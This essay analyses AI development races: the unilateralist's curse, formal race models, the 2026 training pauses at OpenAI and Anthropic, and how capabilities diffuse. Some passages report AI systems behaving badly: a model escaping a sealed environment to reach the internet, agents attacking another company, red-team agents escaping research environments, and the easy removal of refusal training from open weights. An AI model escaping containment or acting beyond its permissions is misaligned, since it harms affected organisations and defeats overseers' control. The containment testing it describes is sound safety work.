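The most obvious remedy is for developers to share their data and reasoning, which may bring them to agree. However, they may not know who else is in the same position, and people often disagree even when they have the same facts. Sometimes the information is dangerous to share, such as when explaining why a design is risky would also explain how to build it.

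Developers who can't talk to each other can each set a higher threshold for going ahead. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than her estimate of the item's value because, if she wins, her estimate was probably too high. Likewise, a developer can ask how good the project would look if everyone else had decided against it. With four agents, under the assumptions Bostrom and colleagues use, each should act only if it estimates the project's value to be above 1. This reduces the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from about 50% to 9%. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that if the agents are identical, the best strategies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent can do better by departing from them alone. That should reassure developers who share a goal, but it doesn't protect them from a developer with a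 different goal.

The last remedy is for developers to defer in what they do, even if they still disagree. They could follow an existing law or hold a vote. Bostrom and colleagues say that letting the tallest person decide would also work in principle, but that nobody would accept it. The table applies the model to five developers, with a true value of −1 for a bad project and +1 for a good one.

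| How the five decide | Bad project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99% |
| One of them decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one of them can veto | under 1% | 42% |

A veto stops nearly every bad project but also more than half of the good ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as another form of the unilateralist's curse, in which one member can block an action instead of taking it alone. Their examples include the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In AI, a single developer could likewise block a safety agreement if the others refused to sign unless everyone did.

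Voting's good results in the table depend heavily on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take an action only because they judged it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. Leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead. In the case of AI, someone who believes that AGI is too dangerous to build is unlikely to run a company that is building it, so even an honest vote among the leading developers would exclude many of the people most likely to vote no.

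Others object that deferring has a bad record. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case themselves and concede that the world might not be better off if everyone in history had followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its case against the principle on that concession. In *Against Multilateralism*, srconstantin (2019) complains that people mistrust actions that need nobody's approval, even when those actions seem to do good. One example given of a unilateral right is the Scandinavian freedom to roam, which lets anyone walk across other people's land without asking.

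Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone usefully corrected for it. Neither reply shows that deferring would have been better on the whole. But the historical record may be a poor guide to AGI, because it comes from a world that survived its mistakes. The case for deferring is much stronger when an action is irreversible and affects everyone. It is weaker for most of what AI developers do, including publishing a warning that their colleagues would prefer to keep quiet.

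### He Jiankui and the gene-editing norm

Scientists have sometimes managed to pause potentially dangerous research together. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until participants at a conference in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

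A later norm in genetics did not hold. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, trying to disable a gene that helps HIV enter cells. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to create such babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. He knew about the norm, and some scientists he told about his plans urged him not to go ahead. A third child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

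This case resembles the at-least-one calculation. Many laboratories had the tools, and as far as anyone knows, all but one held back. The norm was very effective by ordinary standards, but it still failed. If 500 laboratories could have done what He did, and each had a one in 500 chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would have been 63%.

He Jiankui's case is a less clear example of the unilateralist's curse. He said that he wanted to protect children from HIV, and he may have been sincere. But the court found that he had forged ethics documents, which people who honestly disagree with their colleagues don't usually need to do. He also knew the argument against what he was doing, so hearing it again would probably not have stopped him. Someone with the power to stop him might have done so if they had found out in time.

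Public opposition can also slow a technology, though people disagree about how useful this is. In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed AGI online with anonymous invitees, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later published the transcript. One participant suggested that public hostility had delayed the genetic manipulation of humans by more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that the hostility had ruled out good uses along with bad ones and driven the science to other countries. He worried that public fear of AI would lead officials to conclude that their own government must build it first.

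AI developers might do better than the geneticists, because there are fewer of them at the frontier. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) uses a mathematical model of cooperation to study groups that lose out if too few members contribute, and finds that small groups facing a high risk are significantly more likely to coordinate. The leading AI companies are a small group, but they do not all agree that the risk is high, and LeCun says he has no concerns about extinction.

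The harm He did was also limited, and the authorities could punish him afterward. If a careless developer's first AGI took control, no court would be able to punish the developer.

### If a careful developer finishes first

In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped to avoid the need for unanimity by building the first superintelligence. If the first superintelligence determines what happens afterwards, only the group that builds it has to be careful. That group would have to succeed on its first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

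A careful developer would not solve the problem by making only its own AI safe. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) calls this a local solution and observes that most proposals are of this kind. A global solution would ensure that no AI on Earth is dangerous. It might be a ban, a single AI that prevents people from building others, or many AI systems that police one another. The paper argues that some local solutions cannot become global, or cannot do so ethically.

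By the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky was much gloomier. He said that a handful of cooperating projects could not prevent someone else from building a deadly AGI "3 months or 2 years later". He imagined DeepMind building AGI first and another company following within a year. If that company was Anthropic, it might also hold back. A year or so later, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another. Even if the first three groups kept their systems at a safe level, he expected the fourth not to.

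One participant asked why an AGI that did what its users wanted couldn't solve this problem. Since nobody wants a catastrophe, the participant reasoned, the careful developer could offer its rivals the benefits they were hoping for, or use its AGI to stop them. Yudkowsky answered that an AGI powerful enough to stop them would be too hard to make safe in the time available. Another participant restated this as saying that finishing first doesn't help if the careful developer's lead is shorter than the extra time needed to make a working AGI safe.

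This framing is useful because people can disagree about each number separately. Someone who thinks safety will take six extra months and expects a two-year lead can be fairly optimistic. The close contest among today's leading companies suggests that the lead could be very short. But Yudkowsky's belief that safety will take a long time rests on his views about alignment, which many researchers do not share.

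Yudkowsky has since given up on winning the race. When his book on superintelligence came out in 2025, he said he would count it a success only if it contributed to an effective treaty shutting AI down, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. In 2008, he had written that halting a technology tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a treaty can be enforced, because signatories with enough power could then stop other countries without their consent.

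Karnofsky describes a wider range of options on his Cold Takes blog, where he compares AI development to a race through a minefield. Running risks stepping on a mine, but a developer that walks may be overtaken by a less careful one that sets off a mine and kills everyone. The careful developer can look for a safe path and share it, warn others about the mines, and try to get everyone to slow down. It can keep dangerous knowledge from the reckless and help to catch anyone who is about to step on a mine. It can also use its own systems as soon as they are safe, which leaves less for a careless rival to gain or destroy. Most of these options are useful even to a developer that is not in the lead, and none requires taking over the world.

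Yudkowsky's version does require a drastic step, one large enough to stop everyone else, which he calls a pivotal act. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate this. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to one group planning something like this on the world's behalf. If rivals and governments suspect such a plan, they have good reason to race the group or attack it first, and its own staff have less reason to trust their leaders. Critch would rather a developer showed others the danger and let legitimate institutions act on it. He also reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible won't try. Yudkowsky passed this on in his preface to the transcript and added that some people at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than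 destroy the world.

The unilateralist's curse makes Critch's objection stronger. Suppose five careful developers each ask whether their AI is safe enough, and the danger from rivals great enough, to justify disabling everyone else's computers. The developer that acts will be the one with the highest estimate of how justified this is, and that estimate is probably too high. Even a developer that passes every test of good intentions could therefore be wrong to act.

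A pivotal act may be unnecessary if careful developers' defences can hold off a careless developer's AI, as LeCun hopes. The careful developers may have had months to use better systems to repair software and watch for attacks, and the latecomer's AI may be weaker. *Cooperation with and between AGI’s* (2022) discusses a book in which the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, expects a variety of AI systems to hold one another in check, much as the branches of government do under the US constitution. Yudkowsky doubts that people would benefit from this, because superintelligent systems that can make binding agreements with one another might form an alliance that leaves humans out.

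The argument from defence also assumes that the latecomer is weaker. A rival that steals the leader's code starts level with the leader. Even a weaker AI can do great harm if attacking is easier than defending, as Yudkowsky thinks it has been for most of history. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and nobody has built a shield that stops a nuclear explosion.

The balance is likely to vary by type of attack. Once a careful developer's AI finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's makers can often release a fix within days. A vaccine against an engineered virus needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. A three-month lead might be long enough to fix a great deal of software but much too short to vaccinate the world.

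## How racing makes careful developers less careful

A careful developer could also use a three-month lead to make its own system safer, but it might have no lead left by the time it finished. A developer's safety cost, also called the alignment tax, is the time, money or performance it gives up for safety. This cost matters most in a race, where each developer gains by finishing first and can go faster by spending less on safety. Even a developer that fully understands the danger may cut its precautions if it expects a rival to overtake it.

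### Two teams and one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

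A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety s, the other team has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the other team values that at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e).
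- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then works with a probability of almost s − Δ, and it values its own success at 1, so it can expect almost s − Δ.

Overtaking is better if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety of up to Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1, without giving a rival reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula, and in their model the leader chooses this maximum.

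If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of a disaster is 0.7. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can maintain a level of 0.6, and the chance falls to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Neither team in this model is careless in the usual sense, since both know exactly how dangerous their systems are and neither thinks any outcome is worse than a disaster. But when enmity is 1, if the leader raised its safety from 0.30 to 0.31, the other team would rather overtake it with an AI that has slightly more than a 99% chance of causing a disaster than let the leader succeed. The leader knows this and stays at 0.30, though it would choose complete safety if it had no rival.

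### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of a disaster when µ = 1, calculated with their formulas.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
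| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity increases the danger in every case. More teams also increase it here, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. For example, with the importance of skill set at µ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams but 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

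Surprisingly, teams are safest when they have no idea where they stand, because they can only guess whether a small cut in safety would change the result. When teams know that they are nearly level, the leader can take almost no safety precautions without losing its lead. Today's developers are probably closer to the bottom row than the top, since they publish test results and sell access to their models, although they can still hide what they haven't released.

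Secrecy has drawbacks too, so the 2013 model doesn't show that developers should keep more secrets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster could strike them both. The firms race forever only if the risk is low, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The teams in the 2013 model never try to make a deal, so they lose nothing by knowing less. Firms that want to hold back together presumably need a way to tell that the other hasn't sped up.

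Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards methods where skimping on safety gives developers little advantage.

### What the model leaves out

The model covers a single decision about a single prize. Real developers make thousands of decisions over years, sell products along the way, and can change course after an accident. They don't know how safe their systems are, and they may feel much more hostile to one rival than to another. The model also leaves out regulators and agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention some of these simplifications.

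The most important assumption here is probably that safety is purely a cost. But some safety work pays for itself, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files. The assumption is more plausible for precautions against rare disasters, because customers will hardly notice those precautions until a disaster happens.

Safety theory could help by making precautions less of a handicap in the race. Suppose better theory halves that handicap, so that a team's score is c − s/2. The leader can then adopt twice as much safety, 2Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity unchanged at 1, the chance of a disaster falls from 70% to 40%.

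In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show why safety improvements don't always help. Their model has two states racing to deploy a technology that could harm them both. Each can wait, use a version it understands well, or use a more capable but more dangerous version. If researchers make the dangerous version somewhat safer, a state that had avoided it may decide it is now worth the risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

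Suppose a developer counts a win as +1 and a disaster as −1. Its cautious design has a 40% chance of winning and a 2% chance of disaster, for an expected score of 0.38. Its bold design has a 60% chance of winning and a 30% chance of disaster, for a score of 0.30, so the developer picks the cautious one. Then a safety team halves the bold design's chance of disaster to 15%. That design now scores 0.45, so the developer switches to it, and the chance of disaster rises from 2% to 15%.

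The safety team did good work, but it stopped too early. If it had cut the bold design's risk to 1%, the developer would still have switched and everyone would have been safer than before. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a smaller improvement is enough to help when enmity is high, because bitter rivals would have used the dangerous version anyway.

The two models also give different results for close races. In the 2013 model, a race is most dangerous when the teams are level. Stafford and colleagues find that this depends on how hostile the competitors are and how capable the trailing one is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing competitor is very weak, it acts cautiously until it catches up. If they are very hostile and the trailing competitor is fairly capable, it gambles on a risky technology, and the shared risk would fall if it drew level.

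In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. People in a game risk much less than a company does, so this is weak evidence about how often real developers would take such risks. But it does suggest that the pressure of being behind affects people who don't start out reckless.

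### Staying in to keep the careless from leading

A developer that sees all this could drop out. The argument against dropping out is that the race would continue, with less careful developers setting the pace.

The argument for staying in the race can be sound. Suppose a reckless company's AGI would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful company could compete only by cutting enough corners that its own AGI would have a 20% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 35% if the careful company stays and 50% if it leaves, so it should stay, even though a 20% risk is unpleasant.

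But the careful company's presence may also make the reckless one hurry. If the pressure raises the reckless company's risk from 50% to more than 80%, the careful company does more harm than good by staying. The careful company also has to estimate these numbers itself, including how careful it is, while it very much wants to keep working.

Carl Shulman discussed this problem five years before he co-wrote the race model, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He considered someone who cuts back on precautions because a rival is even more reckless and the better chance of beating that rival outweighs the extra danger. He said this argument "is not wrong", but "it goes wrong when it is used in a biased fashion". For example, five companies can each believe that they are the careful one, and at least some of them will be mistaken.

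In the same discussion, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, said he thought that making an AGI safe would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to finish first. Yudkowsky replied that AGI developers kept telling him someone else would get there first if they delayed, while they ignored basic problems that looked fatal to him. He thought people had to stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure before they could see what solving the problem would take. Legg's forecast may well be right, but it gives a developer a reason to finish first only if its AGI would be safer than its rivals' even with the safety work unfinished.

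*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, from the racer's own point of view, that supporters of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the risks of rushing, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Those supporters tend to describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the paper is right, a developer that holds back may face a slower rival than it expects. This seems more likely when the rival is also nervous than when it wants to race, like Karnofsky's worst actors.

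Critics go further and say that the people now using this argument started the race. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reasonably asks why companies that spent years building more and more powerful systems are now warning about where this leads. Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what AI might do in the wrong hands. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, intending it to be safer, and Musk now runs a competing company too. Each time, the founders could argue that the field needed a more careful developer, but the new company also added to the competition.

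Amodei accepts part of the charge, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, that being ahead "accelerates the field". His defence is what he calls a race to the top, in which a leading company makes responsible practices attractive and others copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

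This mechanism is real, and it has the opposite effect from the race model because it makes safety an advantage. But it works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can adopt without giving up much, which may not be true of a six-month delay to test a dangerous system. It is also unclear whether the founders made things worse overall, because Google and others were working on AI before OpenAI existed, and we can't know how fast they would have gone on their own.

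### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework first published in 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses almost exactly the same reasoning as the race model. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Developers that paused would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

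The new policy still requires a delay in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to speed up AI research dramatically. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. And if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until it matches them.

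The lead matters here in much the same way as Δ does in the formula. Anthropic promises to use a large lead for safety, but does not promise to delay if the race is close and some competitor is careless. The 2013 model predicts the most danger in that case, which resembles the contest among today's leading companies. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But this freedom is much weaker than a promise, since every developer already has it.

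When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so it struggled to persuade others to act. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be impossible for one company alone. A RAND report on protecting AI models says the security needed to stop the most capable attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic had met its previous standard at a reasonable cost, but dropped the pledge because of what it expected at higher levels.

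The change may not be simple bad faith, since a promise that a company can't keep may be worse than an honest statement of what it will do. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cautiously takes this view in its assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would be the opposite of Amodei's race to the top.

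The change also illustrates Shulman's warning. Anthropic wrote the rule, will judge whether it has a significant lead, and will profit if it decides it doesn't. That incentive could bias the judgment toward finding no significant lead, even if everyone involved is honest.

### The pauses of 2026

At least two of the leading developers slowed down in 2026, which the race model alone does not explain.

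On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. The pause covered two weeks of training that prepares models for release.

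OpenAI stopped again in September, after a model used a configuration error to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. This time it suspended the training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of AI agents tried to escape from OpenAI's research environments and found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws. It also decided to train its frontier models without internet access for now, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

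Eleven days gave OpenAI time to make useful repairs, but not enough to be certain that its system was secure. Three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*).

Meanwhile, some of the companies' leaders and employees had begun to call for a general slowdown. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. He cited the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with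 authoritarian governments.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk posted that Amodei was right (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). Employees of frontier AI companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

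For some weeks it was unclear whether Anthropic itself would slow down. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding came from METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data and interview its staff.

Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That makes it a better test of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which followed embarrassing failures. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse,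 according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It now waits 14 days before using any newly trained frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work.

Amodei still doesn't want AI development to stop. In the November essay he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are large. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This matters because the case for slowing down rather than stopping depends on the extra time being enough.

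### Why they could afford to slow down

OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and it later had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. In the race model, a lack of safety hurts nobody until someone wins, but in 2026 an unsafe AI model could damage its developer long before that. Some precautions were therefore worth taking even during a race. This is roughly how LeCun expects developers to learn, although it works only for dangers that appear early.

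The developers also gave up fairly little by pausing. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing, which will make up for part of the delay. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. This is a substantial commitment, but the company can reverse it.

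Investors did not immediately punish Anthropic for the delay either. It had raised a record $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially since a broker recommended the shares that day. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slowing down suits the companies, because each new model costs more than the last and investors would like to see a route to profit. If he is right, the companies may be slowing down partly to control costs.

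It also helped that rival companies' leaders were saying similar things. In the model, a team can be more careful when its rivals mind its success less. Altman quickly promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, which is the sort of response that Amodei's idea of a race to the top predicts. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI's researchers want the whole industry to agree on safety rules, because otherwise the more cautious companies will lose to those that ignore the risks (UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*).

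The companies have agreed in public but have not slowed down together, which is much harder. Each pause was one company's own decision. A private agreement between competitors to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei had already warned in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Meanwhile, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down at all.

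Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so he is right on that measure. The delay looks smaller compared with METR's finding. If Anthropic now does in six months what used to take it twelve, a six-week delay brings the total to about seven and a half months, still much faster than a year ago. This comparison is rough because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, but it suggests the delay has offset only part of the recent acceleration.

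The pauses completed so far have lasted days or weeks, while Amodei thinks that alignment research could use another year or two. The race model has little bearing on such short pauses, because a developer can stop for two weeks without seriously risking its place. The model predicts trouble when safety means giving up more than the lead is worth. Amodei has promised to extend Anthropic's delay if he isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Yahoo Finance expects that an extension could start to affect the company's business in the second half of 2027, so its shareholders may not yet have felt the financial cost of a long delay.

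## How technical knowledge reaches less careful developers

Diffusion, the spread of technical knowledge and finished models beyond the developers who made them, shortens a careful developer's lead. While Anthropic waits until January to start training its next model, for example, its rivals can keep learning from the models it has already released. Diffusion also increases the number of organisations able to build something dangerous, which makes it more likely that at least one will.

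### What a rival can pick up

Suppose a careful developer finds a training method that makes its models much better at long research projects, and a less careful rival wants the same thing.

A rival may get a long way just from knowing that a method works. Before the announcement, it has a dozen ideas, too little computing power to pursue them all, and no way to tell which is best. Afterwards, it can put much of that computing power into one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares this to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, other developers still had to work out how to do it, but several produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power.

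A published paper describes the method but usually omits the failed attempts, the data and the small adjustments that made it work. Even incomplete information can be enough to build a similar system. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

Someone who worked on a method can supply much of what a paper about it leaves out, such as which versions failed and what to do when a training run goes wrong. This is why Yudkowsky wanted employees to learn only what their own work required. An employee who changes jobs doesn't normally take the data or the computers, and may know very little about what the old employer's safety team did.

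The rival can also question the finished model, collect a huge number of its answers, and train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic competes with these companies and also uses the accusations to argue for keeping advanced chips out of China.

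Distillation copies only the abilities that show up in the copied model's answers. A possible example comes from British and American government institutes' tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 does well on general benchmarks, but it scored 32.2% on a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Those models gained full control of the target on 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 never did. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so anyone copying Claude would have collected few answers to them. That fits the results, but a developer with fewer chips might do badly on the hardest tasks anyway.

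If the careful developer publishes the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, the rival can skip the training run. The rival gets all of the model's abilities and can train it further, though without the recipe it may not be able to build the next model. Nobody can recall the copies, and they don't come with the safeguards that the developer ran alongside the model, such as monitoring users and banning those who misuse it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, people who have the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

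Someone who steals a model also gets its weights, perhaps with the code and internal notes, and the developer may never find out. OpenAI's founders worried about theft early on. Musk commented on China's plans for AI in a July 2017 email, which OpenAI (2024) later published in a dispute with him: "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of how technical knowledge spreads compare open-weight models with closed ones. Researchers usually take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed model that performed as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such results, which differ partly because they measure different abilities.

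| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, on an index of many benchmarks | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on an index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, on the general index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

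AISI's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, and its higher one from simulated attacks on whole computer networks. It trusts the network tests less because there are fewer of them and they include no active defenders. In 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed on its tests. But the latest comparison uses closed models from before April 2026. That month, two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and it doesn't claim that open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

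The general index may make the followers look closer than they are, since *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Headlines about single releases can mislead in the same way. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, and that ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But the government tests found K3 far behind on hacking, so Amodei could still have been right.

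scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these lags measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A leader considering a pause needs to know instead how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier.

On Epoch's general index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google had released a higher-scoring model five months earlier, and three days after K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scores 158.2. Moonshot's models had gained six points in the five and a half months before K2.6, so at that pace Moonshot needed about six more months to reach GPT-5.5. The estimate rises to about ten months if it uses the slower pace of open-weight progress since Alibaba's best model of July 2025. Both estimates are rough, because each score could easily be off by three points.

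### How long a careful leader's margin lasts

Suppose a careful developer finishes a dangerous new model on 1 January and wants nine months to make it safe. A rival needs one month to decide to copy it, two to work out the method and three to train its own version. When the rival finishes depends on what it learns.

| What the rival learns on 1 January | What it still has to do | When it finishes |
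|---|---|---|
| Only that the model exists | Decide, work out the method, train | 1 July |
| The method as well | Decide, train | 1 May |
| Nothing, but it steals the weights | Almost nothing | Within days |
| Nothing until the leader's release on 1 October | Decide, work out the method, train | 1 April the next year |

The leader keeps its nine-month lead only if it hides even the model's existence and the rival doesn't discover the method independently. Announcing the result shortens the lead by three months, and publishing the method shortens it by five.

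The table also assumes that the rival has as many chips as the leader. A rival with a tenth as many would need thirty months for the same training run.

### Why chips still matter

That tenfold disadvantage is realistic. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

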